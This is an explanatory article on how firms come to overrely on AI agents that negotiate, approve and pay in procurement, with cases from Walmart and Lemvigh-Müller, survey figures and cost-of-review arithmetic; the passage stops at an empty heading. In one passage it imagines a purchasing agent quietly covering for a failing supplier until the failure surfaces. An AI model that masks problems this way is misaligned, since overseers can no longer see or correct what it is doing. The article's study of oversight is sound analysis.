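# Unintended overreliance on AI in high-stakes transactions between firms

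## How AI systems negotiate, approve and pay in deals between firms

A firm overrelies on AI in deals with other firms when it depends on an AI system to negotiate, approve or pay more heavily than the system's error rate and the possible losses justify. The overreliance is unintended when nobody with authority chose it and the firm has not recognised it. The problem has grown with the spread of AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions for a firm, such as making offers or placing orders, as well as giving advice. The firm an agent acts for is its principal.

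*From Automation to Autonomy* (Romano, 2026) traces the use of computers in business purchasing. Early expert systems encoded buyers' knowledge to help evaluate vendors. Next came electronic data interchange (EDI), a fixed format in which two firms' computers exchange orders and invoices, followed by the forecasting tools of the 2010s and today's agents. The older systems mostly followed written rules. An agent built on a language model can read a supplier's email, draft a reply and change an order, even if nobody anticipated that particular email. This makes agents useful, but it also makes their mistakes harder to list in advance.

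The mistakes matter most in high-stakes transactions, where failure would seriously harm the firm or its partners. One large contract can be high-stakes, and so can a long run of small orders that all contain the same error.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a wholesaler needs $2 million of steel tube. The purchase starts with a request from the warehouse and ends with a bank transfer, and an AI system can play one of three roles at every step in between. It advises when it only supplies a draft, a ranking or a warning and a person decides. It approves when its decision lets the purchase proceed without a person's consent. It executes when it takes the step itself. A firm can combine these roles, for example by letting an AI agent negotiate but requiring a manager to approve the final deal.

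| Step | AI advises | AI approves | AI executes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Forecasts demand, drafts the request | Clears the request against policy and budget | Raises the request when stock runs low |
| Choice of supplier | Ranks suppliers and bids | Accepts the best-ranked bid | Asks for quotes and notifies the winner |
| Negotiation | Suggests a target price, drafts clauses | Accepts terms within set bounds | Trades offers with the supplier and closes |
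| Approval | Summarises the deal for the approver | Consents in the approver's place | Records the consent and unlocks the order |
| Purchase order | Drafts the order | Clears the draft for sending | Sends the order, which commits the firm |
| Supplier's confirmation | Points out changed prices, quantities or dates | Accepts a confirmation that matches | Updates the firm's records |
| Matching of order, delivery and invoice | Points out differences | Clears the invoice for payment | Books the invoice or queries it with the supplier |
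| Payment | Proposes a payment date | Releases the payment run | Transfers the money |

People still make most of the decisions in the early steps. Romano describes agents that check purchase requests against policy, collect information on suppliers and route approvals, while procurement staff still decide the award, the commercial trade-offs and the high-value exceptions. The consultancy AlixPartners' *The Future Of Procurement* (2026) also describes agents that scan past spending, build long lists of suppliers, send out requests for quotes and compare the bids in minutes. At one car-parts supplier in Romano's article, software of this kind cut sourcing time from 12–14 weeks to 6–8, and managers still handled the final negotiations. Managers in that position still choose the supplier, but they choose from bids that software has found and scored.

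AI agents have advanced furthest in negotiation. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, sort current practice into assisted, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous stages. At the assisted stage, a multinational utility uses contract software that detects upcoming renewals and drafts the new contract, and perhaps the covering email, but does not send them. Semi-autonomous systems accept pre-approved clauses or adjust a price within set limits. At Maersk, the Danish shipping group, a semi-autonomous system negotiates with suppliers and a human expert approves the final agreement. Fully autonomous systems close deals alone, as Walmart's does for some low-margin goods that it buys often. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone were using AI at scale to negotiate binding terms.

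An approver must then consent before the transaction can go ahead. Once the approver has agreed and the order has gone out, the firm is committed, and the remaining steps mainly serve to catch discrepancies. The supplier's confirmation should repeat the order. Clerks or software later compare the order with the invoice and the record of what arrived, and if the three agree, or differ by less than a preset tolerance, the firm pays.

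These late checks test only whether the documents agree with one another, so they miss a mistake that appears in all of them. If an agent orders 10,000 lengths of tube when the warehouse needed 1,000, and the supplier confirms, delivers and bills for 10,000, every match succeeds. A bad price that the agent itself negotiated passes in the same way. Only someone who reviews the deal before the order goes out, and who has an independent idea of what the firm needs and what it should pay, can stop such a mistake cheaply.

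### Order confirmations at Lemvigh-Müller

Lemvigh-Müller, one of Denmark's largest wholesalers of steel, plumbing, heating and electrical products, uses AI agents for a single step, the supplier's confirmation. The account comes from SAP, which sells the technology the agents run on, but it is unusually concrete.

The wholesaler sends about 175,000 purchase orders a year to more than 2,000 suppliers. Some confirmations come back through EDI, but around 60% arrive as unstructured documents such as PDFs, which procurement officers had to compare with the orders by hand. Earlier attempts at automation had disappointed the firm. Then a project manager in procurement successfully used ChatGPT to match one confirmation to its order and emailed the IT director. The firm had agents in production ten weeks after the first tests.

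One agent picks the confirmations out of incoming mail, and another extracts prices, quantities and delivery dates from the PDF. A matching agent then compares those details with the order in SAP's system. If it finds a deviation, it flags the case for further handling, so the AI only advises. If the details match, the process continues, and the AI has approved the confirmation without an officer reading it.

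A firm will notice false alarms in such a system far more readily than missed changes. If the extraction agent misreads a correct price, the matching agent reports a deviation, and checking the file takes somebody a few minutes. But if the extraction agent overlooks a change that the supplier made, the confirmation passes as a match and nobody checks it. The error may surface when the goods or the invoice arrive, or not at all. A change in any term that the agents do not compare would go unnoticed in the same way. The project did find weaknesses in the firm's standing data, including its Incoterms, the standard trade terms that determine which side pays for freight and bears the risk in transit.

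A heading in SAP's account refers to more than 100,000 automated confirmations, but this probably describes the project's intended scale. The entire unstructured stream is about 105,000 confirmations (60% of 175,000), and the agents have so far gone live only for selected supplier inboxes and business areas. Lemvigh-Müller expects the project to free the equivalent of three to four full-time employees over time for work on complicated orders. According to SAP, it was too early to measure the effect on error rates, but the IT director was already considering similar agents for invoice processing and order management.

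A consumer who lets an AI assistant buy a pair of shoes runs a much smaller risk than a wholesaler that uses AI to handle its orders. The sum is modest, the purchase happens once, the price is on a public web page, and a shopper in the European Union can usually return goods bought online within 14 days. A wholesaler has almost none of these protections. Its orders can run to millions, and a software fault affects every order of the same kind. It negotiates price together with volume, freight, delivery dates and penalties, so there is often no shelf price to compare a deal with. Other people's plans also depend on its systems. At Lemvigh-Müller, agents update delivery data almost immediately and customers see the result. This is a real improvement on manual updates, which took hours or days, but a wrong date now reaches customers just as quickly.

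Firms also have less legal protection than consumers. Statutory rights to cancel mostly apply to consumers, so firms have to write their own protections into the contract. Revilla and Saenz urge firms to agree on disclosure of AI use and on procedures for redress, because regulatory requirements between businesses may be less defined. They also hold that the company, not the software, is responsible for an AI tool's mistakes.

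### How many firms let AI act without approval

Published figures for AI use among firms range from 18% to 100%. Much of that variation arises because surveyors asked different groups and counted different things as use.

The broadest evidence comes from a U.S. Census Bureau survey. In the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of American businesses reported using AI in some business function from December 2025 to May 2026, as did 37% of those with at least 250 employees. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 117,000 responses to the same survey, a response rate of around 10%. They found that sourcing was among the functions least likely to use any AI and that wholesale was among the sectors lagging in adoption. Only 10.1% of the businesses that use AI had replaced an employee's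 task with it in the previous six months, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. That is just under 2% of all American businesses.

Other surveys give far higher numbers. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared the Census figure of 18% with 78% from an Atlanta Fed survey that weights each firm by its number of employees. Weighting explains only part of the gap, because the same method raises the Census figure only to 32% in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The rest must come from differences in the samples and the questions. The highest figure comes from a consultancy's poll of procurement organisations, reported in FreightWaves' *AI readiness lagging in procurement*, in which all of them used AI in some form and 11% felt fully ready to deploy it at scale.

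Letting AI act goes further than using it, and the best figures on this come from private sources. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling AI agents, compared with 22% from smaller organisations. Scaling meant they had gone beyond pilots in at least one function. But much of this activity is in IT, knowledge management and software. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, which breaks down the survey by function, reports that only 5% of respondents were scaling agents in supply chain or inventory management, and 5% in strategy and corporate finance.

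A Forrester survey of 1,279 decision-makers in early 2026 found that 11% of core workflows in finance departments ran autonomously with minimal human input. The figure appears in material for a payments vendor. British regulators surveyed financial firms and counted individual uses of AI instead of workflows. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that three quarters of firms used AI. The Stack reports that, in the same survey, 2% of these uses involved fully autonomous decisions and a further 55% involved some degree of automated decision-making. These figures are old for this subject, and the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* mentions that an update is in progress.

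Some sources claim much higher figures. CIO Dive cites a June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. Autonomy can mean permission to sort mail or permission to spend money. Zapier sells automation software, but even in its survey, reported in Steele's *88% of enterprises now use or test AI agents* (2026), only 30% of leaders at firms with agents said that the agents do most of their tasks without human intervention. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents in the Enterprise* (2025), a phone survey of 60 people in corporate finance, every fully automated action still needed a person's approval.

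None of these figures measures how many firms let an AI system commit money to another firm without anyone approving it. The share is probably under 10% of all firms and much higher among the largest buyers, but this is an inference from related figures.

In the spring of 2026, the research company Gartner surveyed 213 procurement executives at organisations with at least $500 million in revenue. *Cost is where AI delivers the least value in procurement* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 18% had fully defined when AI may operate autonomously and when a human must approve, the lowest score among the seven preparations in the survey. This finding bears more directly on unintended dependence than any adoption rate. Some of the other 82% surely have partial rules, or no agents that would need any, but most of these large firms with professional buyers still lacked a complete rule on who decides. The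 same survey hints at pressure on human checks. *AI Not Reducing Purchasing Cost for Supply Chain* (MH&L News) reports that 34% of procurement chiefs see very high value from AI in staff productivity and speed, against 23% in purchasing costs and commercial outcomes. If AI mainly saves time, each human check reduces that saving.

Some figures on AI use are forecasts, not measures of current practice. Revilla and Saenz cite a Gartner prediction that half of all companies will use AI tools to help negotiate supplier contracts by 2027. In a Gartner (2026) survey of 469 chief executives and other senior leaders, 27% expected their organisations to operate primarily without human intervention by the end of 2028. In mid-2025, however, only 15% of the 360 IT application leaders surveyed by Gartner (2025) were considering, piloting or deploying agents that need no human oversight.

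### Reliance, overreliance and the value of a check

Reliance means acting on an AI system's output, or letting the system act, without an independent check. This can be reasonable, as when a wholesaler lets software reorder screws. It becomes overreliance when the system's error rate and the size of the possible loss do not justify skipping the check.

Overreliance is unintended when nobody with authority chose it and the firm has not recognised it. Typically, the firm's rules still require a human approver and its records still show an approval on every order, but the approvers no longer check the orders. If a board knowingly waived review of large orders to save money, accepting a risk it ought to have refused, its overreliance would be reckless but intended.

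Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion and discount evidence against it, can weaken human review. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, where a person acts on wrong advice, from errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. An approver who signs an inflated order because the agent recommended it commits an error of commission. If a procurement officer checks only flagged confirmations and misses a changed delivery date in an unflagged one, that is an error of omission. A system that shows people only deviations makes this second kind of error more likely.

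Whether a check is worth having is a matter of arithmetic. Let e be the chance that the AI is wrong on a given transaction, d the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, L the loss that catching an error avoids, and c the cost of the check. Without a check the firm expects to lose e × L per transaction. A reviewer removes the share d of that loss, so the check pays when

e × d × L > c

The loss L is usually less than the value of the order, because a firm that overpays or receives the wrong goods seldom loses everything. The cost of review, c, should include wages, delays and the good deals that a nervous reviewer blocks.

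Suppose a mistake on the $2 million order of steel tube would cost a tenth of the order's value, so L = $200,000. Suppose too that the AI errs on 1% of such orders and that a review costs $150. A reviewer who catches half the errors saves the firm 0.01 × 0.5 × $200,000 = $1,000 per order on average, well above the cost of the review. If the reviewer catches only 5%, the saving drops to $100, which is less than the review costs. The review breaks even if the reviewer catches 7.5% of the errors.

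The two reviewers look the same in the firm's records because both approved the order. But the firm's expected loss per order is $1,000 with the careful reviewer and $1,900 with the inattentive one. A firm that mistakes an inattentive reviewer for a careful one is unintentionally overrelying on the AI, and its expected loss is $900 more per order than it thinks. Dropping a review that fails the test would save $50 an order but leave the full $2,000 of expected loss, so a failed test is also a reason to ask whether the review can improve, or whether the AI should handle such orders at all.

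On small orders, by contrast, a $150 review costs more than it saves. On a $2,000 order with $200 at risk, a reviewer who catches half the errors saves $1 on average, and a perfect reviewer would save $2. Romano warns that tail spend, the many small purchases that a large firm has too few staff to negotiate one by one, often comes with duplicate supplier records and missing category codes that cause AI to make mistakes. But even if the AI had an error rate of 20%, the reviewer who catches half the errors would save only $20.

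When a check costs less, it is worth making to prevent smaller losses. Lemvigh-Müller expects to save the work of three to four employees across some 105,000 confirmations, which is about three minutes each, or perhaps $3 of an officer's time. With e at 1% and d at 50%, reading a confirmation would then pay whenever a missed change could cost more than $600. The wholesaler surely has some orders above that threshold and some below it. But the 1% is an assumption, and a firm that has not measured its error rate cannot tell which of its confirmations are worth reading.

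The calculation for a single small order also leaves out repetition. If one software fault puts $200 at risk on each of 10,000 orders, the total at risk is $2 million, and a 1% chance of such a fault is an expected loss of $20,000. An audit that would find the fault half the time is therefore worth $10,000, although reading any one of those orders is worth about a dollar.

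## The case for delegating more transactions to AI

A firm can also lose money by relying on AI too little. It may pay people to check small orders when each check saves only a dollar, or it may accept a supplier's price because no buyer has time to negotiate. Consultants think such caution costs firms a lot. In AlixPartners' survey of chief procurement officers, only about 5% of organisations had fully deployed AI across procurement, while 60% were planning or piloting it. In *The rise of autonomous, intelligent procurement*, Bain & Company estimates that firms that deploy AI well can save a further 3–7%, and criticises most procurement teams for merely adding it to old systems. Both consultancies sell advice on adopting AI, and Bain's estimate rests on its own experience.

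In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to sharply cut the costs of using a market, such as learning prices, negotiating and writing contracts. Ronald Coase proposed in 1937 that these costs shape what firms do for themselves and what they buy. An agent can hold many negotiations at once, start them months early and keep going when a person would settle to save time, so deals that nobody would have attempted become worth attempting. Shahidi and colleagues add that it can be rational to use an agent that makes somewhat worse decisions than a person if it costs far less. Their analysis is theoretical and mostly about consumers, and they leave open whether markets as a whole would gain. One of the five researchers works at Amazon. They note that AI-written job applications can flood employers because they take little effort to produce, and requests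 for quotes could flood suppliers for the same reason.

### Purchases that nobody negotiates

The argument is most persuasive for tail spend. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, procurement departments normally negotiate only with their major suppliers, which make up about 20% of suppliers and 80% of the budget. The rest get standard terms. Buyers of software subscriptions also often accept the seller's renewal without negotiating. Vertice (2026), which sells a negotiating agent for software purchases, says three in four tail-spend software contracts renew without review.

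Vladimir Keil, who runs the procurement start-up Lio, made the case for negotiating agents in a podcast interview in October 2026. According to a Chinese account of the interview, 鲍's *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, Keil said that big firms without agents don't bother to haggle over purchases below $50,000. Even an imperfect agent therefore carries almost no risk on these purchases, because it is still better than not negotiating.

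An AI agent that negotiates less well than a human buyer can still be worth using if it costs much less. Suppose a buyer's time costs $1,500 per negotiation and the buyer gets 3% off, while an agent costs $150 and gets 1.5% off. Negotiating is then worthwhile on purchases above $50,000 for the buyer and above $10,000 for the agent. On a $40,000 purchase, the agent would save $600, a net gain of $450 after its cost, while the buyer would save $1,200, a net loss of $300.

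Software might even negotiate some of these purchases better than a person would. Tim Baarslag, a researcher at the Dutch institute CWI, points out in its *Negotiating with a robot* that buyers have little practice negotiating for goods such as shopping carts because they seldom buy them.

But Keil's claim that there is almost no risk holds only if the agent cannot agree to anything worse than the firm's standard terms. Those terms may be expensive, but the firm knows what they are. An agent that can trade concessions can also give away too much in thousands of contracts.

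Suppliers will also adapt. A software seller that charges $40,000 when nobody questions its invoices can ask for $42,000 once it expects an agent to haggle, then let the agent win back $2,000. The buyer would record a saving of nearly 5% but pay the same as before. Shahidi and colleagues expect something similar in consumer markets, where sellers may respond to capable agents by making their prices harder to compare.

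### Walmart's negotiating chatbot

The best-known evidence comes from Walmart, which hired the start-up Pactum to negotiate with small suppliers through a text chatbot. The main account is a November 2022 *Harvard Business Review* article, "How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations". Two University of Arkansas professors, Remko van Hoek and Mary Lacity, wrote it with Walmart executives.

People decide what Pactum's chatbot may do before it contacts any supplier. *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions* (Kahn, 2021) describes how Pactum's staff ask the client what it wants on price, delivery, payment dates and quality guarantees, which trade-offs it would make among them, and what it will never accept. The client's buyers choose the suppliers. The chatbot then asks each supplier questions that reveal the supplier's priorities, and looks for the deal that is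 worth most to the client while leaving the supplier reasonably satisfied.

MIT Sloan Management Review gives examples of the trades a client can allow. The client can pay a supplier earlier in return for a discount. It can promise 60 days' written notice before ending a contract, instead of a clause that lets it leave at any time. It can also offer the supplier a chance to sell more products and larger volumes. Suppliers can make counteroffers and take time to think.

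These limits make the chatbot much more predictable than an agent that composes its own offers. Van Hoek calls it "controlled AI" in Walton College's *Cultivating Innovation at the Intersection of Academia and Industry*, and MIT Sloan Management Review describes the outcomes of such tools as deterministic, with no possibility of surprise. That assurance applies only when people have fixed the possible trades in advance, so it doesn't cover an agent that reads a supplier's email and writes a new clause in reply.

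Walmart's Canadian business tested a chatbot for three months to negotiate purchases not meant for resale, such as carts and fleet services. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of suppliers, against a target of 20%, and took 11 days on average. Walmart saved an average of 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and got more time to pay.

Later accounts differ on which suppliers the 64% covers. Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023), which quotes the article at length, reports 100 suppliers invited and 89 in the pilot, and applies the 64% to the 100. ASCM's *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart* applies it to the suppliers that took part. The total is therefore either 64 or 57 agreements, both about three times the target.

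The sources also disagree about the payment terms. ProcureCon Supply Chain's *Here's How Walmart Used an AI Chatbot to Automate Supplier Negotiations* reports that they were extended by 35 days, but Talking Logistics quotes a passage in which they were extended "to an average of 35 days". ASCM reads it the same way, so the second version is almost certainly right. Nobody can calculate the gain without knowing the original terms, but it was probably modest. If borrowing costs 6% a year, ten more days to pay are worth about 0.16% of an invoice, and 35 more days would be worth under 0.6%.

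Walmart later used the chatbot in the United States, Chile and South Africa, and extended it to mid-tier suppliers, transport rates and some goods for resale. The agreement rate rose to 68% and average savings to 3%, a figure that Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* attributes to Pactum. The software could handle 2,000 negotiations at once. About three quarters of suppliers said they preferred it to a human negotiator, though a Walmart executive quoted by Gizmodo compared it to self-checkout, which some customers love and others avoid.

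An article in MIT Sloan Management Review reports even higher average savings from Walmart's chatbot, 7% to 10%. The rise from 1.5% could reflect better software, different goods or a different way of counting, but the published accounts don't show which. The article's larger totals, including over $7 billion of automated negotiations at Walmart International, also include online auctions, where competition between suppliers can lower prices without any AI.

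### How far to trust the savings

All of these results come from people with a stake in them. Walmart executives co-wrote the main article, and Pactum supplied the software and some of the figures. The two professors are more independent, but van Hoek also teaches and coaches Walmart executives and helps other companies explore Pactum. Lacity says "we study early adopters who are successful", so their research would be unlikely to include a firm whose chatbot annoyed its suppliers and saved nothing.

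Defenders can reply that customers pay for this software out of the savings. Kahn reports that in 2021 Pactum charged either a quarter of the first-year gains, with a minimum of $120,000 a year, or a $120,000 annual licence fee plus $600 to $6,500 per successful negotiation. At a saving of 3%, a customer needed $4 million of negotiated spending to cover the licence fee. A customer who thought the gains were imaginary would dispute the bill or leave, and Pactum now claims more than 50 large clients with $55 billion of spending.

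This is decent evidence that the savings are at least partly real, but weaker evidence of their size, because the procurement department that agrees the figure with the vendor also gets credit for the savings. Gartner's finding that procurement chiefs value AI more for saving time than for cutting costs also casts some doubt on the vendors' claims.

The pilot also had no control group, so its results cannot show what price the firm would have got if someone or something else had negotiated the same deal. Defenders answer that small suppliers were previously on fixed terms, so the old terms are the natural comparison. That is reasonable for a short pilot, but market prices change over several years, and a 3% reduction would be a below-average result if prices generally fell by 4%.

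Comparing the new terms with the old ones also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the AI and how much came from simply asking suppliers to renegotiate. Walmart might have got much of its 1.5% savings by emailing every supplier a form with the same menu of trades. A firm could test this cheaply by sending the form to a randomly chosen half of its small suppliers and the chatbot to the other half. Because the chatbot can handle 2,000 negotiations at a time, the firm would have an answer within weeks. None of the published accounts describes such a test.

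The savings figures also show no deduction for what the buyer gave up. For example, the chatbot might save 1.5%, or $1,500, on a service that costs $100,000 a year, in return for 60 days' notice. If the firm stops needing the service, the notice period costs it up to $16,400, so a 10% chance of this happening in a given year is enough to wipe out the saving. Careful buyers price such concessions when they set the limits, but a mistake in that pricing would affect every contract the chatbot signs.

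### Distrust of algorithms

Those who want more delegation also argue that firms hold back because people seem to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a machine's. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this tendency in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their experiments, participants could tie their pay to forecasts made by a statistical model or by a person, for example on how well business students would do. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human.

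A manager who returns all orders to human buyers after one embarrassing mistake by an agent may be showing the same aversion. If the agent errs on 1% of orders and the buyers on 3%, the manager has tripled the errors. But aversion is a mistake only when the algorithm is better. The experimenters knew it was better because they could compare every forecast with the outcome. A firm that has measured neither error rate doesn't know this, so its manager's caution may be sensible.

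People are not always averse to relying on algorithms. *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, found that people often gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Letting a person amend an AI agent's offers may therefore make the firm more comfortable with the agent, whether or not the amendments improve the deals.

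Buyers have other reasons to resist automated negotiation. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that many see negotiation as their specialty and fear that software will replace them. To overcome this resistance, Walmart made automated negotiation the default and had buyers document why they opted out. The rule probably corrects for prejudice against the software, but it also makes the software the easier choice on deals that need a person.

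### The gap between capability and permission

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers a more direct measure of excessive caution. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied millions of interactions and concluded that its models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". In Claude Code, its programming agent, the longest 0.1% of stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users were partly catching up with what existing models could do.

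For comparison, Anthropic cites an estimate by the research organisation METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. It warns that the two numbers measure different things, since METR's is based on how long the tasks take people, in tests where mistakes have no consequences. METR's estimate is also for a 50% success rate. A firm may let an agent attempt a program that works half the time, because it can test the program before using it, but it would not release payments on those odds.

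Mistakes in coding are relatively easy to fix, and nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's wider sample were in software engineering. Finance and e-commerce made up a few percent each. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of all actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An order that binds the firm to a supplier is also irreversible, so we can learn little from the data about how much autonomy a purchasing agent can handle.

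Defenders of delegation can point to experienced users of Claude Code, who let it run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and intervening. That can work while a program is still being written, but it works less well in a negotiation, where the supplier may accept the agent's offer before anyone intervenes.

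### From small contracts to large ones

Even if every saving at Walmart is real, success with shopping carts is weak evidence that AI can handle a five-year contract for a custom-built part. Shahidi and colleagues point out that a person selling a house mostly cares about price and speed, so an agent needs few instructions, while a buyer cares about dozens of things and cannot list them all. A standard contract for carts is like selling the house, but a contract for a critical part is like buying one, and the firm may not think to tell the agent about the term that matters most.

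Defenders reply that firms can extend an agent's authority gradually. Lio begins with negotiations of $10,000 or $20,000, in which the agent proposes each move and a person confirms it. Bao reports that as customers gain trust, they let the agent negotiate alone on purchases of tens and then hundreds of thousands of dollars. Lio keeps engineers involved in supply contracts worth hundreds of millions. Vertice goes further, advertising "no ceiling on contract value" for an agent that can run negotiations from start to finish.

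Extending delegation gradually from small deals to large ones is the right approach, but a clean record on small deals justifies less trust than it appears to. Suppose people have carefully checked 100 of an AI agent's $20,000 deals and found no serious mistakes. By a standard statistical rule, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. If a mistake costs a tenth of the contract, the expected loss is up to $60 per deal, which most firms would accept. On a $300,000 contract it is up to $900, assuming the agent is as reliable on large contracts as on small ones.

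## The case that firms come to depend on AI without deciding to

People who worry about dependence on AI rarely object to starting an agent on small purchases and giving it more authority as it proves itself, but they expect this process to go wrong in practice. They think the agent's authority will grow through many separate decisions, each of them sensible, and will grow faster than the evidence that supports it. The firm will then depend on the AI far more than anyone there decided it should.

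Much of this argument is older than AI agents. It comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

### Bainbridge on watching a machine

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants in which a computer runs the process and a human operator watches for faults. A company installs such a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, because if the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

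Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. She added that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The half-hour limit probably matters less in purchasing, because an approver handles separate orders, can take a break between them, and usually has hours to decide. But the effect of a long good record should apply there too, and clicking "approve" is as easy to do without thinking as writing a number in a log.

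Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until the failure is too large to control. An AI purchasing agent could do the same. Suppose a wholesaler's main supplier delivers a little later each month, and the agent fills the gaps with orders from more expensive suppliers. The shelves stay full, so nobody asks about the main supplier until it stops delivering.

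A more accurate agent makes it harder for the approver to stay alert, but it can still be safer overall. If an agent errs on 10% of orders and an alert approver catches 90% of the errors, 1% of orders go out wrong. If an agent errs on 0.1% of orders and the approver catches nothing, 0.1% go out wrong. The danger is that the firm will assume the second approver is as alert as the first and so give the agent larger orders.

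### From a $5,000 pilot to an $80,000 limit

Suppose the wholesaler tries out an agent that places orders, starting with standard items under $5,000, where a mistake costs little. A manager approves every order before it goes out. This is how a careful firm should begin, but the agent then builds its record on the firm's easiest orders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. A manager who has seen the agent order screws correctly for months may trust it too much with custom parts.

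The manager approves 300 orders and finds no errors. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three puts the highest error rate consistent with n error-free checks at about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 checks. If the agent erred on 1% of orders, the chance of getting 300 right in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and statisticians conventionally reject an error rate only when the observed result would have less than a 5% chance of occurring.

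This assumes that the manager would have caught every error. A manager who catches half the errors has in effect made 150 checks, so the true error rate could be 2%. If the manager catches only 5%, perhaps because approving many harmless requests has dulled their attention (approval fatigue), the error rate could be 20%. The firm's records would show 300 clean approvals in all three cases.

The firm now lets the agent place orders of up to $5,000 without approval. Over the next two years it doubles the limit four times, to $80,000. The table uses invented figures to show how this could affect a wholesaler with 10,000 orders a year.

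| Limit | Orders a year that nobody reads | Value of those orders | Value added by the latest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 6,000 | $12 million | |
| $10,000 | 7,500 | $22 million | $10 million |
| $20,000 | 8,500 | $36 million | $14 million |
| $40,000 | 9,200 | $56 million | $20 million |
| $80,000 | 9,600 | $78 million | $22 million |

Each rise covers fewer new orders than the one before, so it looks like a smaller change even though it hands over more money. The last rise affects only 400 orders a year, and the manager who agrees to it never has to consider the whole move from $12 million to $78 million.

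The $80,000 limit may even be right. Suppose again that a review costs $150 and catches half the errors, and that a mistake costs a tenth of the order's value. If the agent errs on 1% of orders, a review pays for itself only on orders above $300,000, so the limit is cautious. If the agent errs on 10% of the larger orders, a review pays for itself above $30,000, and the limit is far too high. The 300 clean orders in the pilot don't show which error rate applies to larger orders, because none of them was for more than $5,000.

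The wholesaler could find out with modest effort. If it carefully checked about 30 orders between $40,000 and $80,000 and found no errors, it could rule out an error rate much above 10%. At 400 such orders a year, that would take about a month. Ruling out a rate much above 1% would take 300 error-free checks, or nine months.

But the firm has to make these checks before it raises the limit, or keep checking a sample of orders afterwards. Once the agent can place orders on its own, nobody reads them, and a clean record means only that nobody has complained. Overpriced orders rarely lead to complaints, and the supplier has no reason to make one.

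Firms raise junior buyers' spending limits in much the same way, and this usually works. But a buyer who is unsure how to handle a large contract often asks a colleague for help, while an AI agent may not detect that an order is unlike those it has handled before.

### Advice that becomes a decision

The manager still has to approve each order above $80,000. The agent ranks the bids, recommends one and summarises the deal. At first the manager reads the bids too, but the recommendation is nearly always sensible and the summary takes a minute to read. After a few months she reads only the summary. This is a reasonable use of her time if the summary is reliable, but she can no longer notice anything the agent leaves out.

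The firm's rules have not changed, so she still appears to be the one deciding. In its survey of earlier research, *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) describes the risk that AI assistance can reduce scrutiny and make human oversight look more robust than it is.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. Approval software often makes rejecting the agent's choice more work than accepting it. Accepting takes one click, while rejecting may mean reopening the bids, writing to suppliers and explaining the delay to the warehouse.

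But labelling data is low-stakes, and a manager who must answer for a $200,000 order has more reason to be careful. According to the report, the strength of automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the direction of the effect in purchasing than of its size.

### Fewer people with less time

The agent has now freed much of the purchasing team's time, and the firm gives the team other work, which is usually why it bought the agent. Lemvigh-Müller, for example, plans to do this.

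The new work makes the remaining checks weaker. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental research, found that complacency about automation occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone does not overcome it. An approver who used to do little but check orders and now also manages difficult suppliers works under these conditions. The change that makes the agent profitable may therefore also weaken the firm's checks, even though the approver is as competent as before.

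Reassigning staff also makes the earlier decisions harder to reverse. Once the budget includes the savings, restoring a check requires funding for a new salary. The firm may also train fewer buyers because it expects the AI to take over more of their work, and it can eventually lose the skill to do that work itself. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) uses the term "anticipatory disinvestment" for when firms stop developing people's abilities before machines can replace them, which then makes replacement more likely.

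### Changes made by the vendor

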